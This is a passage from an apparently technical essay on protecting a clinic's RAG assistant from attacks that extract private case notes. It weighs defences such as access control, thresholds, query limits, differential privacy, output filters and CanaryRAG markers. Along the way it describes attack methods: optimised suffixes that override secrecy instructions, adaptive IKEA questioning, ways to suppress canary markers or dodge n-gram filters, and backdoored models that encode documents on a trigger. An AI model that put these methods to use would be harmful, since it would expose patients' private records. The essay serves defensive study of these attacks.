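where $I(D; Y \mid q)$ is the number of bits that the answer reveals about the notes, on average, to someone who already knows the query. The answer can't reveal more than the summary contains. A summary of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can contain at most $L \log_2 V$ bits, so if software cuts every summary to 50 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, the limit is about 750 bits per query.

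This limit holds whatever the attacker types, but it still allows a lot to leak. Fifty tokens are nearly 40 words, more than enough for the 12-word sentence about Anna Berg's fluoxetine. An attacker who could choose which part of a note the summary copied could also collect an 800-token chunk in 16 queries. The guarantee limits only how much text a summary can copy, regardless of whether that text contains a harmless fact or a diagnosis.

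The attacker may well be able to choose what the summary includes, because the summariser usually needs the patient's question to decide this. Its prompt then contains instructions, raw notes and the attacker's text, like the original assistant's prompt. A suffix could make it return a copy of the notes labelled as a summary. The answering model would still have to repeat that copy, so the attack must work twice. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the other, the whole attack would succeed 64% of the time. Using the same model for both steps would make the attack easier, since one suffix might work on both.

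### How much summarising helps

The measured benefit of summarising varies greatly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared defences in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* and found that summarising left 67% of the original leakage on average and required 4.8 times as much computation. It reduced the share of chunks recovered from 97.4% to only 76.0% in one attack on medical conversations, and from 49.6% to 10.4% in a different attack on Wikipedia text. The attackers knew the subject of each collection and could send up to 1,500 queries. When attackers did not know the subject, summarising sometimes reduced leakage almost to zero. Xie and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Zeng and colleagues, in which summarising halved the success of extraction.

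Zhang and colleagues found that a summariser significantly reduced leakage in LeakDojo but also made the answers less faithful to the retrieved text. They think the summaries broke up the context that the answering model needed. A shorter summary leaks less but is more likely to leave out something important. In a clinic, for example, a summary might keep the name of a drug but omit the kidney condition that makes the drug dangerous.

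Some defences described as summarising provide no isolation. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the summary defence is only an instruction to the answering model to summarise the documents, which remain in its prompt. On a Vietnamese medical collection, it cut one attack's word-overlap score from 100 to 4.17, but on the Chinese collection the same attack's score fell only from 60.71 to 36.08. Like a secrecy instruction, this defence depends on the model following the operator's instructions, so an optimised suffix might override it as MARAGE overrode the ban on copying.

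### Taking the query away from the summariser

An attacker can't manipulate a summariser that never sees the query. The clinic could therefore rewrite all its notes in advance and let the assistant search only the rewritten versions. The benchmark tested one such method, SAGE, on Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. SAGE reduced leakage more than instructions to summarise or to keep the text secret did. The average similarity in meaning between the outputs and the retrieved text was still 53.1 out of 100, as expected from rewriting meant to preserve meaning. VAGUE-GATE, which rewords sensitive passages after retrieval, gave only moderate protection.

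According to the benchmark's estimates, rewriting 112,000 medical conversations in advance with SAGE would take more than ten days and cost about $217, and rewriting 517,000 company emails would cost about $6,100. A clinic could probably afford $217, although it would also have to rewrite each new note. The larger problem is that SAGE rewrites the text before patients ask their questions, so it must either keep details that might identify someone or remove details that a later answer might need.

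Where the questions are predictable, the clinic could restrict the summariser's output instead. For "How long does a cough usually last after pneumonia?", the summariser might return only a whole number of weeks from 1 to 16, and ordinary software would reject anything else. Even a summariser fully controlled by the attacker could then leak at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per accepted answer. An answer this short can't contain a name or a sentence from a case note, but it also can't include an explanation of why the patient's cough has lasted so long.

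## Restricting what can be retrieved

The clinic can also limit which case notes the retriever fetches. A model can't copy a note that never enters its prompt, whatever suffix the attacker uses, so this approach doesn't depend on a filter that recognises attacks or a model that obeys instructions.

### Access control

The strongest limit is access control applied before the search. When the clinic adds a document to the knowledge base, software records which people or groups may read it, and every chunk inherits that list. When a patient asks a question, the retriever searches only the chunks that this patient may read. For a user $u$, it replaces the knowledge base $D$ with

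$$D_u = \{d \in D : u \text{ may read } d\}$$

and then picks the nearest chunks as before. The system has to take the user's identity from the login, not from the query, because an attacker can claim in a query to be a doctor.

If $F$ stands for the notes that the user may not read and $Y$ for the answer, then

$$I(F; Y \mid q, D_u) = 0$$

Someone who already knows the query and the permitted documents learns nothing about the forbidden ones from the answer. This holds for every query, provided that the model wasn't trained on the forbidden documents and that they don't reach the prompt some other way.

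Some systems search the whole collection and then discard the forbidden chunks. This also keeps their text out of the prompt, but restricting the search itself avoids two problems. If the nearest chunks are all forbidden, discarding them leaves the model with no source text for the patient's question, even when a useful leaflet ranked just below them. An attacker may also learn from the missing results that the clinic holds notes on a certain topic.

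Most access-control failures are probably ordinary mistakes, such as an index that still has last month's permissions. Copies of the notes in saved conversations or cached answers need the same protection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a retrieval policy does not protect secrets that an operator has put directly in the system prompt.

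Published results also support access control, though less clearly than the logical argument does. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG defences and grouped them by what each mainly measured. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 4% of the studies that measured whether a system blocked access, compared with 38% of those that measured copied text. But the access group also includes systems that merely refuse to answer, and the 4% may be low partly because few studies of any kind tested adaptive attackers.

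### When every user may draw on the documents

Access control would solve the clinic's problem if the assistant needed only public leaflets and the patient's own record, because an attacker could then steal only their own notes. But the clinic wants every patient to benefit from notes on earlier patients without being able to read them. Access control can protect those notes from a patient only by blocking that patient's queries from searching them, and then the assistant can't use the notes to answer that patient.

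A publisher has a similar problem if its RAG system lets subscribers ask questions about a textbook they aren't allowed to download. Xie and colleagues argue that such systems must disclose some content to be useful, so the realistic aim is to prevent users from rebuilding the collection. They advise keeping highly confidential material out of RAG systems.

That advice seems right for identifiable case notes, because a single leaked note can seriously harm a patient. Most of the remaining measures limit how many documents an attacker gets. They suit the publisher better than the clinic, because the publisher loses little if one page leaks.

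### Why leakage is close to a product

Zhang and colleagues' finding that total leakage is close to a product helps to show what such limits can achieve. Suppose an attacker sends $N$ queries and the retriever returns $k$ chunks for each, so that at most $kN$ different chunks could leak. Coverage $C$ is the number of different chunks retrieved, divided by $kN$. The leak rate $S$ is the share of queries that leak at least one retrieved chunk, by Zhang and colleagues' 0.5 threshold. Total leakage $L$ is the number of different chunks leaked, again divided by $kN$. Then

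$$L \approx C \times S$$

In one case, a version of Zeng and colleagues' attack targeted a RAG system that used Gemini-3-flash and the collection of financial texts. Coverage was 0.677 and the leak rate was 0.985. Their product, 0.667, is close to the observed leakage of 0.668. With 200 queries and five chunks per query, the observed leakage amounts to about 668 of the collection's 57,638 texts.

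The relation should hold when a model is as likely to copy a chunk the attacker has already seen as a new one. To test it, Zhang and colleagues paired the topics from each of six attacks with the copying command from every attack, using Qwen-3-8B and a collection of scientific texts. The observed leakage was usually close to the product of coverage and leak rate. With one attack's topics, for example, coverage stayed between 62.3% and 63.4% for all six commands, while the leak rate ranged from 47.5% to 99.5% and total leakage rose with it from 29.8% to 63.2%.

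Multiplying coverage by the leak rate can greatly overestimate leakage when a model copies only some of the retrieved chunks, because a query counts as a leak even if the model copies only one. In another set of runs, with Qwen-3-32B and the scientific texts, coverage was 82.8% and the leak rate was 26.0%, which gives a product of 21.5%, but actual leakage was only 5.9%. If each leaking query had exposed one of its five chunks, leakage would have been about 4.3%, so partial copying explains most of the gap.

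Under this relation, halving coverage roughly halves leakage, and halving the leak rate too cuts leakage to about a quarter. The relation also limits how much leakage an optimised suffix can add. In the Gemini case, the model already leaked on 98.5% of queries, so even a perfect suffix could have raised leakage only from 66.8% to 67.7% unless it also improved retrieval.

### Similarity thresholds

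A similarity threshold makes the retriever return only chunks that are close enough to the query, even if that means fewer than $k$. Systems often measure closeness by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(e_q, e_d) = \frac{\langle e_q, e_d \rangle}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_d\|}$$

which reaches 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Attack queries designed to reach every part of a collection often match nothing in it well, so a threshold should stop many of them.

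*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this with six attacks on four collections: medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter texts and Pokémon entries. It also compared three embedding models and four language models. Five of the attacks used the same copying command, so differences in what they retrieved came from the rest of the query. The benchmark scores retrieval separately from copying. Its retrieval score is

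$$\frac{\text{number of different target chunks retrieved}}{\text{total number of chunks retrieved, counting repeats}}$$

The table gives this score as a percentage, averaged over the four collections.

| How the attack writes its queries | No defence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Tokens tuned towards embeddings of unrelated text | 56.9 | 28.7 |
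| Tokens tuned away from chunks already extracted (DGEA) | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| Natural text that continues extracted chunks (CopyBreak) | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Harmless-looking questions (IKEA) | 24.5 | 31.3 |

The threshold cut DGEA's score by more than half, but IKEA's rose from 24.5 to 31.3. IKEA's score could rise even if it obtained fewer different chunks, because the threshold also shrinks the total that the score divides by. Suppose 200 questions retrieve 800 chunks without a threshold, of which 196 are different, for a score of 24.5%. If a threshold lets through only 400 chunks, of which 125 are different, the score rises to 31.3% even though the attacker has 71 fewer different chunks. For the same reason, the drop in DGEA's score probably understates how much the threshold helped against it.

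The similarity of the queries to the chunks explains most of the pattern. On the medical conversations, similarities clustered around 0.2 for the two attacks with tuned tokens and around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. A threshold of 0.3 therefore stopped many of the tuned queries but few of the natural ones. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 stopped nearly all the attacks, but also made the retriever miss many more of the documents that honest users needed.

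Other tests found similar drawbacks. Liu and colleagues reported that Zeng and colleagues' distance threshold reduced copying but lowered the ROUGE-L score of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents. This would harm the operator much more than the attacker. With the threshold, the paper's own attack, which uses natural language and adapts to what it has already extracted, obtained 24.6% of a medical collection in 100 queries, compared with 25.5% to 30.4% without it, depending on the model.

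A clinic also can't copy a threshold from someone else's system. Zhang and colleagues' retriever already required a similarity of 0.75, and attacks on it still reached coverage of up to 88.8%, while a threshold of 0.7 stopped almost everything in the benchmark. The two systems probably compute or scale their scores differently. The clinic would have to measure the similarities of real patients' questions before choosing a threshold, and patients who describe their symptoms vaguely would probably be the first to lose useful results.

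### How a suffix changes the search

An optimised suffix can keep the attacker from retrieving the text they want, because the retriever embeds the whole query, including the suffix. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, and that a question about pneumonia and the note the attacker wants both have the embedding $(1,0)$. A different note has the embedding $(0.6,0.8)$. The question's cosine similarity is 1 to the wanted note and 0.6 to the other. If a suffix moves the query's embedding to $(0.5,0.5)$, the similarities become 0.71 and 0.99, and the retriever ranks the other note higher.

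Searches seem to keep returning the same few chunks when the whole search text is gibberish. The benchmark paper attributes the low score of random tokens to this effect, which it explains by their embeddings being unlike those of normal language. A suffix attached to a natural question should have less effect, and a longer question should dilute it further.

MARAGE's tests had no retriever, but He and colleagues used one to test a version of GCG adapted to make models copy retrieved documents. They counted a document as extracted if the output was within about 10% of the original in edit distance. After 300 queries to a collection of 1,000 medical conversations, the GCG attack had extracted 27.3% of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27.0% with GPT-4o mini, 29.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and 6.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zeng and colleagues' plain command extracted 23.5%, 23.1%, 23.6% and 7.6%, respectively.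 The suffix therefore can't have ruined retrieval, but it added little to a plain command. When the system prompt forbade disclosure, the GCG attack extracted 10.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and nothing with the other three models.

In some designs, the suffix would not interfere with retrieval. LeakDojo's pipeline has an optional component that rewrites the query for the search, but the language model still receives the original. If the rewriting drops a suffix, the retriever gets a clean question and the model still gets the attack. An operator who rewrites queries should consider giving the model the rewritten version instead of the original, although this could lose details that the patient included.

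### Fewer chunks and fewer queries

An attacker who sends $N$ queries and receives $k$ chunks per query can extract at most $kN$ chunks, so the operator can lower the maximum by reducing either number. If the clinic returns five chunks per query and allows each account 20 queries a day, one account can obtain at most 100 chunks a day and would need at least 100 days to extract 10,000 notes. With 20 chunks per query, it would need at least 25 days.

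Returning fewer chunks slows an attacker down but doesn't stop them. He et al. varied the number of chunks returned, $k$, from 5 to 20 and gave the attacker just enough queries to retrieve all 1,000 documents if none came up twice. The attack extracted about 30% of the collection at every setting. Lowering $k$ from 20 to 5 raised the number of queries needed from 50 to 200 and cut the yield per query from about 6 documents to about 1.5. Returning fewer chunks can also make normal answers worse, because the passage a patient needs may rank sixth and be left out when $k = 5$.

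Query limits work best when they are low, because attacks find new documents quickly at first and then slow down. Zhang and colleagues followed one attack that chooses new keywords as it goes:

| Queries | Share of the collection covered |
|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% |
| 2,000 | 62.7% |
| 3,000 | 72.9% |
| 4,000 | 78.2% |
| 5,000 | 82.2% |
| 6,000 | 83.7% |

A limit of 500 queries would have stopped this attack at 30.4%, but a limit of 5,000 would have made almost no difference. Few patients would ever ask 500 questions, so the lower limit would rarely affect them, although it could obstruct staff who use the assistant all day. An attacker with ten accounts could still send 5,000 queries, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the clinic checks who opens an account. It would protect a clinic that gives accounts only to registered patients much better than a public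 website.

The clinic could also limit how many different notes an account may retrieve, instead of how many questions it may ask. A patient who asks ten questions about one illness will probably retrieve many of the same notes each time, while an attacker tries to avoid repeats. None of the studies discussed here tested such a limit. It would sometimes block a patient with several unrelated illnesses and would not stop someone who wanted one particular person's note.

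### Reranking and topic boundaries

Many RAG systems use a reranker, a second model that examines the retriever's candidates more carefully and ranks them by relevance. Adding one barely reduces leakage, though it might be expected to remove private notes with little bearing on the question. Averaged over six language models in LeakDojo, adding a reranker changed total leakage from 24.7% to 20.1% on the financial texts, from 11.5% to 10.6% on a medical collection, and from 5.7% to 6.2% on the scientific texts. The overall correlation between reranking and leakage was weak and not statistically significant ($r = -0.186$, $p = 0.117$).

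This isn't surprising, because a reranker scores text by its relevance to the query, and the attacker writes the query. If the attacker asks about pneumonia, another patient's pneumonia note is highly relevant. Reranking also adds a model call to every question, so a clinic should adopt it only if it improves the answers.

Xie and colleagues describe RAGFort, a defence that adjusts the embeddings in the index so that different topics lie further apart. This should make it harder for an attacker who has found one group of documents to find the next. RAGFort also restricts how answers are generated, to limit the fine detail they expose about any one topic. The operator has to rebuild the index and change how the model produces text, which may be impossible with a closed model.

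Clearer boundaries between topics may do little against an attacker who doesn't need to move gradually from one topic to the next. The attack by He et al. sometimes restarts with random public text to find a new group of documents, then explores around whatever it finds. When they added as many public articles to the collection as there were private documents, to obstruct the attack, it still extracted 33.5% of the private ones.

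### Replacing the documents

If the assistant searches only synthetic documents, even a perfect copying attack returns synthetic text. SAGE does this by rewriting the whole collection in advance. Xie and colleagues say it aims to remove both the private details stated in a document and those a reader could infer from it.

The benchmark tested SAGE only on fiction and game texts, so its results can't show how many real patients would remain identifiable. A rare disease, an unusual job and the date of an accident may together identify a patient even if the name is removed, but another patient with the same disease may need some of those details.

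Methods that remove or replace only the sensitive details have the same problem. Liu and colleagues report that one anonymisation method still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on emails. Anonymising names and other identifying terms could also reduce the share of relevant documents found by up to 35%.

Having someone check that the rewritten notes are medically correct and no longer identify anyone would probably cost a clinic far more than rewriting them.

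### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces judgements about which details are sensitive with a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two knowledge bases that differ in a single note, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure that produces an answer. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers $A$,

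$$P(M(D) \in A) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in A)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding a patient's note can raise the probability of any answer by at most 10.5%, for example from 0.010 to about 0.011. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, so the definition guarantees almost no privacy. The limit also weakens as the attacker asks more questions. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. More careful accounting can give a smaller total, but the clinic would still need to limit queries.

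Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that researchers have applied it to retrieval scores and embeddings, among other things. Noise in the scores makes it less certain which notes the retriever will choose, but if the chosen notes enter the prompt unchanged, the model can still copy them word for word. To protect the text, the privacy guarantee has to cover the answer as well as the search.

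Strong privacy guarantees can make the answer unusable. Liu and colleagues cite a method that adds noise to the model's next-token probabilities. At strict settings, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.05, the perplexity of its text rose uncontrollably. They also found six studies that reported a privacy limit or a similar indirect measure without testing how much text leaked, which makes this approach hard to compare with the others.

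Differential privacy works well for questions that many notes help answer. If hundreds of patients had a pneumonia cough for about the same time, removing one patient's note barely changes the typical duration, and a little noise can hide the difference. If only one note records a rare reaction to a drug, an assistant with strong differential privacy has to answer almost as though that note didn't exist, even when the patient asking is having the same reaction.

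## Filtering the output

When the assistant has to use other patients' case notes, access control can't keep those notes out of the prompt. But the clinic's software can still check the answer before the patient receives it.

Output filtering is well suited to catching verbatim leakage. The software has both the answer and the exact chunks that went into the prompt, so it can look for copied text without interpreting the query. It makes no difference whether the attacker used a plain request, a disguised one or a string of gibberish. The filter can also use ordinary text matching, which a suffix can't manipulate as it might manipulate a second language model.

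Even a simple output filter should stop most MARAGE attacks, because MARAGE tunes its suffixes to produce exact copies, which are the easiest to detect.

### Matching word sequences

The simplest filter looks for runs of words that occur in both texts. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ consecutive words in a text $x$, the filter flags an answer $y$ when

$$G_n(y) \cap G_n(d) \neq \varnothing$$

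for any retrieved chunk $d$. With $n = 8$, a single shared run of eight words is enough. The software can do this while the model is still writing, as long as it holds back the most recent words until they pass.

The choice of $n$ is a compromise between missed leaks and false alarms. Anna Berg's note, "Anna Berg takes 20 mg of fluoxetine every morning for panic attacks", has 12 words. If the assistant prints "each morning" instead of "every morning", the longest shared run is seven words, and a filter with $n = 8$ misses a nearly perfect copy. A filter with $n = 5$ would catch it but also flag many harmless answers, since a stock phrase such as "twice a day with food" is five words long.

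In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every verbatim match with a model's training data. The model still leaked that data in slightly altered form when they made small changes to the style of the prompt, and in some cases when they left the prompt unchanged. A RAG filter only has to compare each answer with a few chunks rather than a whole training set, but near-copies can get past it in the same way.

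Liu and colleagues tested an eight-word filter on Wikipedia and scientific documents. The filter deleted matching passages from the answer and left the rest. The attacker could send three queries, adapting each to the previous answer. Half of these attacks on Qwen2.5-3B produced a visible copy of at least 20 consecutive tokens when there was no defence, and none did with the filter on.

That filter normalised both texts before comparing them, so it ignored superficial differences in how they were written. The table shows why this matters by giving the share of copying attacks that still worked with each filter, counting only attacks that had worked without a filter.

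| Attack | Model | Plain matching | Normalised matching | Matching over the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes how words are separated | Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Changes how words are separated | Phi-4-14B | 100.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Spreads the copy over four answers | Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Spreads the copy over four answers | Phi-4-14B | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

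Plain matching was almost useless against a trivial change of format. Normalising fixed that, but it only works for changes the operator has anticipated.

Spreading a copy over several answers rarely helped the attacker here. The 2.6% and 7.7% were one case out of 39 and four out of 52. Shorter pieces would probably get through more often, since a filter that checks each answer separately can't flag a piece of seven words. Checking the whole conversation solves this problem for one account, but an attacker could divide the work among several. This check may also cause more false alarms, because a patient who asks many questions about the same illness will gradually receive more of the same text.

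False alarms were already common with the normalised filter. In a separate test with four models, it found a match in 7.3% to 16.7% of answers to ordinary questions. These matches did little harm because the filter deleted only the matching words, and accuracy scores fell by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the clinic blocked the whole answer instead, between one patient in 14 and one in six would get no answer. But deleting words can also be dangerous in medicine, because an answer missing a dose or the word "not" could mislead the patient.

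### Why the choice of score matters

ROUGE-L copes better with small changes because it allows gaps, so the copy of Anna Berg's note with "each" still matches 11 of the 12 words. How the filter behaves then depends on whether it uses recall $R$ (the matched share of the chunk), precision $P$ (the matched share of the answer) or the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the assistant copies a 100-word chunk in full into a 400-word answer, and the other 300 words are unrelated. Recall is $100/100 = 1$, because the whole chunk has leaked. Precision is $100/400 = 0.25$, so

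$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

A filter that blocks answers with an F1 score above 0.5 would let this one through. More generally, a chunk of $c$ words copied whole into an answer of $a$ words has an F1 score of $2c/(c+a)$, which falls below 0.5 when the answer is more than three times as long as the chunk.

LeakDojo's output filter can miss a leaked passage when the answer also contains enough other text. The filter blocks an answer when the F1 score exceeds 0.5, but Zhang and colleagues count a chunk as leaked when recall exceeds 0.5. They chose recall because extra text around a leaked passage doesn't make the leak less serious, which is also a reason to use recall in the filter.

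They tested the filter with DeepSeek-V3 and the collection of financial texts, using the disguised requests that had passed the intent classifier. In one case, leakage fell from 59.6% of the maximum with only the intent classifier to 26.5% with both filters. Across six attacks, each with two disguises, 28% to 58% of the leakage remained. They didn't report how much the output filter reduces leakage on its own.

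The mismatch between the two scores could explain much of what remained. The retriever supplied five chunks per query. If the chunks are equally long and the model copies all five, each makes up a fifth of the answer and has an F1 score of 0.33. Comparing the answer with all five chunks joined together would catch that case but miss an answer that copies just one chunk, because recall would be 0.2 and precision 1, which also gives an F1 score of 0.33. The clinic's filter should therefore calculate recall separately for each chunk.

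A recall cut-off doesn't have to be very precise. Zhang and colleagues measured leakage at several recall thresholds and found that when a model copies, it usually copies whole chunks. In one attack on o4-mini with the medical collection, leakage was 60.6% at a threshold of 0.3 and 60.5% at 0.9. Partial copying was more common with company emails, where leakage from a plain command fell from 24.8% to 12.0% between the same thresholds. Recall is less reliable for short chunks, because a long answer about antidepressants may contain most of the words of a 12-word note in the same order, spread among hundreds of others, without having copied anything.

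A filter can look more effective than it is when the same score is used to block outputs and to measure leaks. *RAGLeak* counted an attack as successful only if ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5, and the similarity filter it tested used the same cut-off. The filter therefore removed every output that could have counted as a success, and the success rates of the three attacks tested, which copied or paraphrased documents, all fell to zero. Paraphrases that scored below 0.5 still got through, but the study did not count them as leaks.

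### Marker strings

Comparing texts can't easily distinguish a stolen passage from a legitimate answer that happens to use the same words. Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG to avoid this problem. After retrieval, it inserts random strings of characters into the chunks, by default at the beginning of each sentence. A normal answer wouldn't normally include these markers, but a model that copies a chunk will tend to copy them too, perhaps partly because the induction heads described earlier work on random tokens.

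The software checks the answer in small blocks as the model writes it. It releases each block only after checking the next one, so that it can catch a marker split between the two. If it finds a marker, it stops the answer. The filter doesn't change the documents, the index or the model.

An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to omit them or to alter the output so that they are unrecognisable. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second model in parallel, giving it the same query, one of the retrieved chunks with its markers, and an instruction to reproduce the chunk. The markers should appear in this second model's output. If too many are missing, something in the query has probably suppressed them, and the system raises an alarm.

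Xie and colleagues compared CanaryRAG with three other defences on collections of 500 chunks. The earlier results for summarising come from the same comparison. One of the two attacks picks new keywords as it goes, and the other writes text that continues the chunks it has already extracted. Attackers could use all 1,500 attempts, even after setting off alarms. A chunk counted as recovered if its ROUGE-L score against the output exceeded 0.5 and its embedding was very close to the output's. The table gives the percentage of chunks recovered.

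| Collection and attack | No defence | Reranker | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations, keywords | 97.4 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Medical conversations, continuation | 73.4 | 72.4 | 65.4 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, keywords | 78.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, continuation | 49.6 | 48.0 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| Biomedical texts, keywords | 71.0 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
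| Biomedical texts, continuation | 63.4 | 62.6 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 0.2 |
| Computation relative to no defence | 1.00 | 1.06 | 4.80 | 3.25 | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG left about 4% of the original leakage on average, compared with 60% for RAGFort, the next best defence. It nearly doubled the computation, but answers took about as long as before because the two models run in parallel. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

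The second model is essential against attackers who adapt. On the medical conversations, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary attacks, 94.1% of attacks that told the model to suppress the markers, and 95.6% of those that altered the output to hide them. Without the second model, the last two rates fell to 51.8% and 23.4%. Xie and colleagues wrote these adaptive attacks themselves and ran them on only one system, so a determined outsider might do better.

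### False alarms and blocked accounts

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries, far fewer than the word-sequence filter did. In the earlier example of a clinic with 100,000 queries, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.15% would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 9% to nearly 40%.

With so few false alarms, the clinic could block an account after several of them. Xie and colleagues calculated how often this would affect honest users. If each query has a false-alarm probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least $k$ false alarms in $W$ queries is

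$$\sum_{i=k}^{W} \binom{W}{i} p^i (1-p)^{W-i}$$

For a patient who asks 20 questions, with $p = 0.0015$ and a limit of three alarms, this probability is about four in a million. If $p$ turned out to be 5% with real patients, the probability would be about 8%, and the clinic would have to allow more alarms before blocking anyone.

At a detection rate of 94.1%, an attacker would usually reach the limit quickly, averaging only 0.2 undetected queries before the third alarm. But this estimate also assumes that queries are independent. As with query filters, an attacker can reuse a wording that works, and an honest patient whose normal way of asking sets off the alarm will set it off repeatedly.

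### Would CanaryRAG stop an optimised suffix?

None of the attacks in these tests used an optimised suffix. An ordinary MARAGE suffix would probably trigger the alarm, because it makes the model copy everything in the retrieved text, including any markers. A suffix tuned to copy the text without the markers would be harder to detect.

The second model is supposed to catch such cases, since its query would contain the suffix too. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, the second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model chosen to save computation, while the main models came mostly from the Llama family. Suffixes often fail to transfer between models. If a suffix suppressed the markers in the main model's output but did not affect Qwen, Qwen would reproduce its markers as usual and CanaryRAG would raise no alarm. Using the same model for both tasks might prevent this, but it would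 take more computation when the main model is large. Researchers could test both arrangements by tuning suffixes on chunks that contain markers.

### Altered and encoded copies

A model can also encode a document so that text matching finds no overlap with the original, but the attacker can still decode it. In *RAGLeak*, the attacker trains a model to encode its retrieved documents whenever a query contains a secret trigger, then distributes the model for others to install.

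The study tested CanaryRAG on this attack and on a similar one that copies documents openly. On medical conversations, CanaryRAG cut the success rate of open copying from 94–100%, depending on the model, to at most 1%. None of the three defences tested cut the success rate of encoded copying by more than 10 percentage points on any model or collection. CanaryRAG's second model may have failed to help for the same reason that it might miss a suffix. It reproduces the markers normally if it is not the model the attacker tampered with.

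This is a different threat from a patient who only types queries, and the clinic can reduce it by installing models from sources it trusts. An attacker who can't control training has to ask for the encoding or tune a suffix to produce it. The models in *RAGLeak* had three billion parameters and learned the encoding from thousands of examples. A suffix would have to produce the same behaviour without any training, and the copying mechanism would help less because the encoded words don't match the text being copied. But larger models may be able to encode text on request, so the clinic can't rely on this being difficult.

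### When copying is legitimate

Some answers should quote their sources. A patient may ask for the exact wording of a leaflet, or want to see their own test results. Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate quotation mostly concerns public documents, which a filter like theirs does not need to protect. This suggests that the clinic could label each document as quotable or protected and compare answers only with the protected ones.

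Labels don't remove every conflict. Liu and colleagues left the permitted text out of the comparison, but their filter still interfered with up to 9.4% of permitted quotations because they matched other, protected documents. A clinic would probably see this often. The eight-word phrase "Take one tablet by mouth twice a day" could appear both in a leaflet and in many patients' notes. The clinic could make the filter ignore any phrase that also occurs in its public documents. Such a phrase reveals little by itself, but it may reveal a patient's treatment if the answer also names the patient.

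CanaryRAG has the opposite problem, since it can miss short quotations. A model that quotes one sentence in the middle of a normal answer might leave out the marker because the marker looks like an error. If the query also contains nothing that suppresses markers in the second model, the quotation passes. Letting short quotations through would be good for leaflets but bad for case notes, because a single sentence is enough to reveal Anna Berg's diagnosis.

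### When blocking reveals what is stored

A filter's decision can reveal information about the notes. Suppose an attacker suspects that a patient's record contains a particular sentence and gets the assistant to write it. If the filter blocks the answer, the guess was probably right. Otherwise, the guess was probably wrong or the retriever didn't fetch the note. The attacker could use this to confirm a diagnosis or to find out which of four possible doses a patient takes (up to two bits of information).

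The form of a filter's response can help the attacker. LeakDojo's filter replaces a blocked answer with a warning that mentions possible information leakage, so the attacker knows why the answer disappeared. Deleting only the matching words reveals even more, because the gaps show which words matched. In Liu and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker could use these deletions to choose the next query.

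A vague error message that the assistant also uses for other failures would reveal less. The clinic could also have the model rewrite the answer in different words so that the user doesn't notice the block, although the extra delay might reveal it. The filter could also ignore any match with words that the user typed in the query. The attacker learns nothing new from seeing those words repeated, and if the filter never blocks them, the attacker can't use a block to confirm a guess. An attacker could still describe the sentence without typing it, so this would only make guessing harder.

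### Leakage in paraphrase

The largest gap in output filtering is that an attacker may not need the original words. *Connect the Dots* (2026) distinguishes open demands for verbatim text from implicit attacks, in which the attacker asks harmless-looking questions and pieces together the facts in the answers. One implicit attack is IKEA, which Wang, Qu and colleagues introduced in *Silent Leaks* (2025). According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), IKEA picks out important concepts from the questions and answers so far and uses them to write the next questions. If an answer about coughs mentions a drug, the attacker might ask about that drug next. None of the questions needs to look suspicious, and the assistant answers each one in its own words, as it should.

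A verbatim filter blocks answers whose overlap with the notes exceeds a threshold, so it would pass nearly all answers like the ones IKEA obtained from the Chinese medical collection in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Passing a paraphrase below the threshold isn't an error by that criterion, so even a filter that makes no errors could let through every diagnosis in the collection.

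LeakDojo's figures for IKEA measure verbatim or near-verbatim copying, not this kind of leakage. Zhang and colleagues added an explicit copying command to the attack to compare it with the others. With one of the disguises, the output filter reduced the modified attack's leakage from 52.0% to 30.0%.

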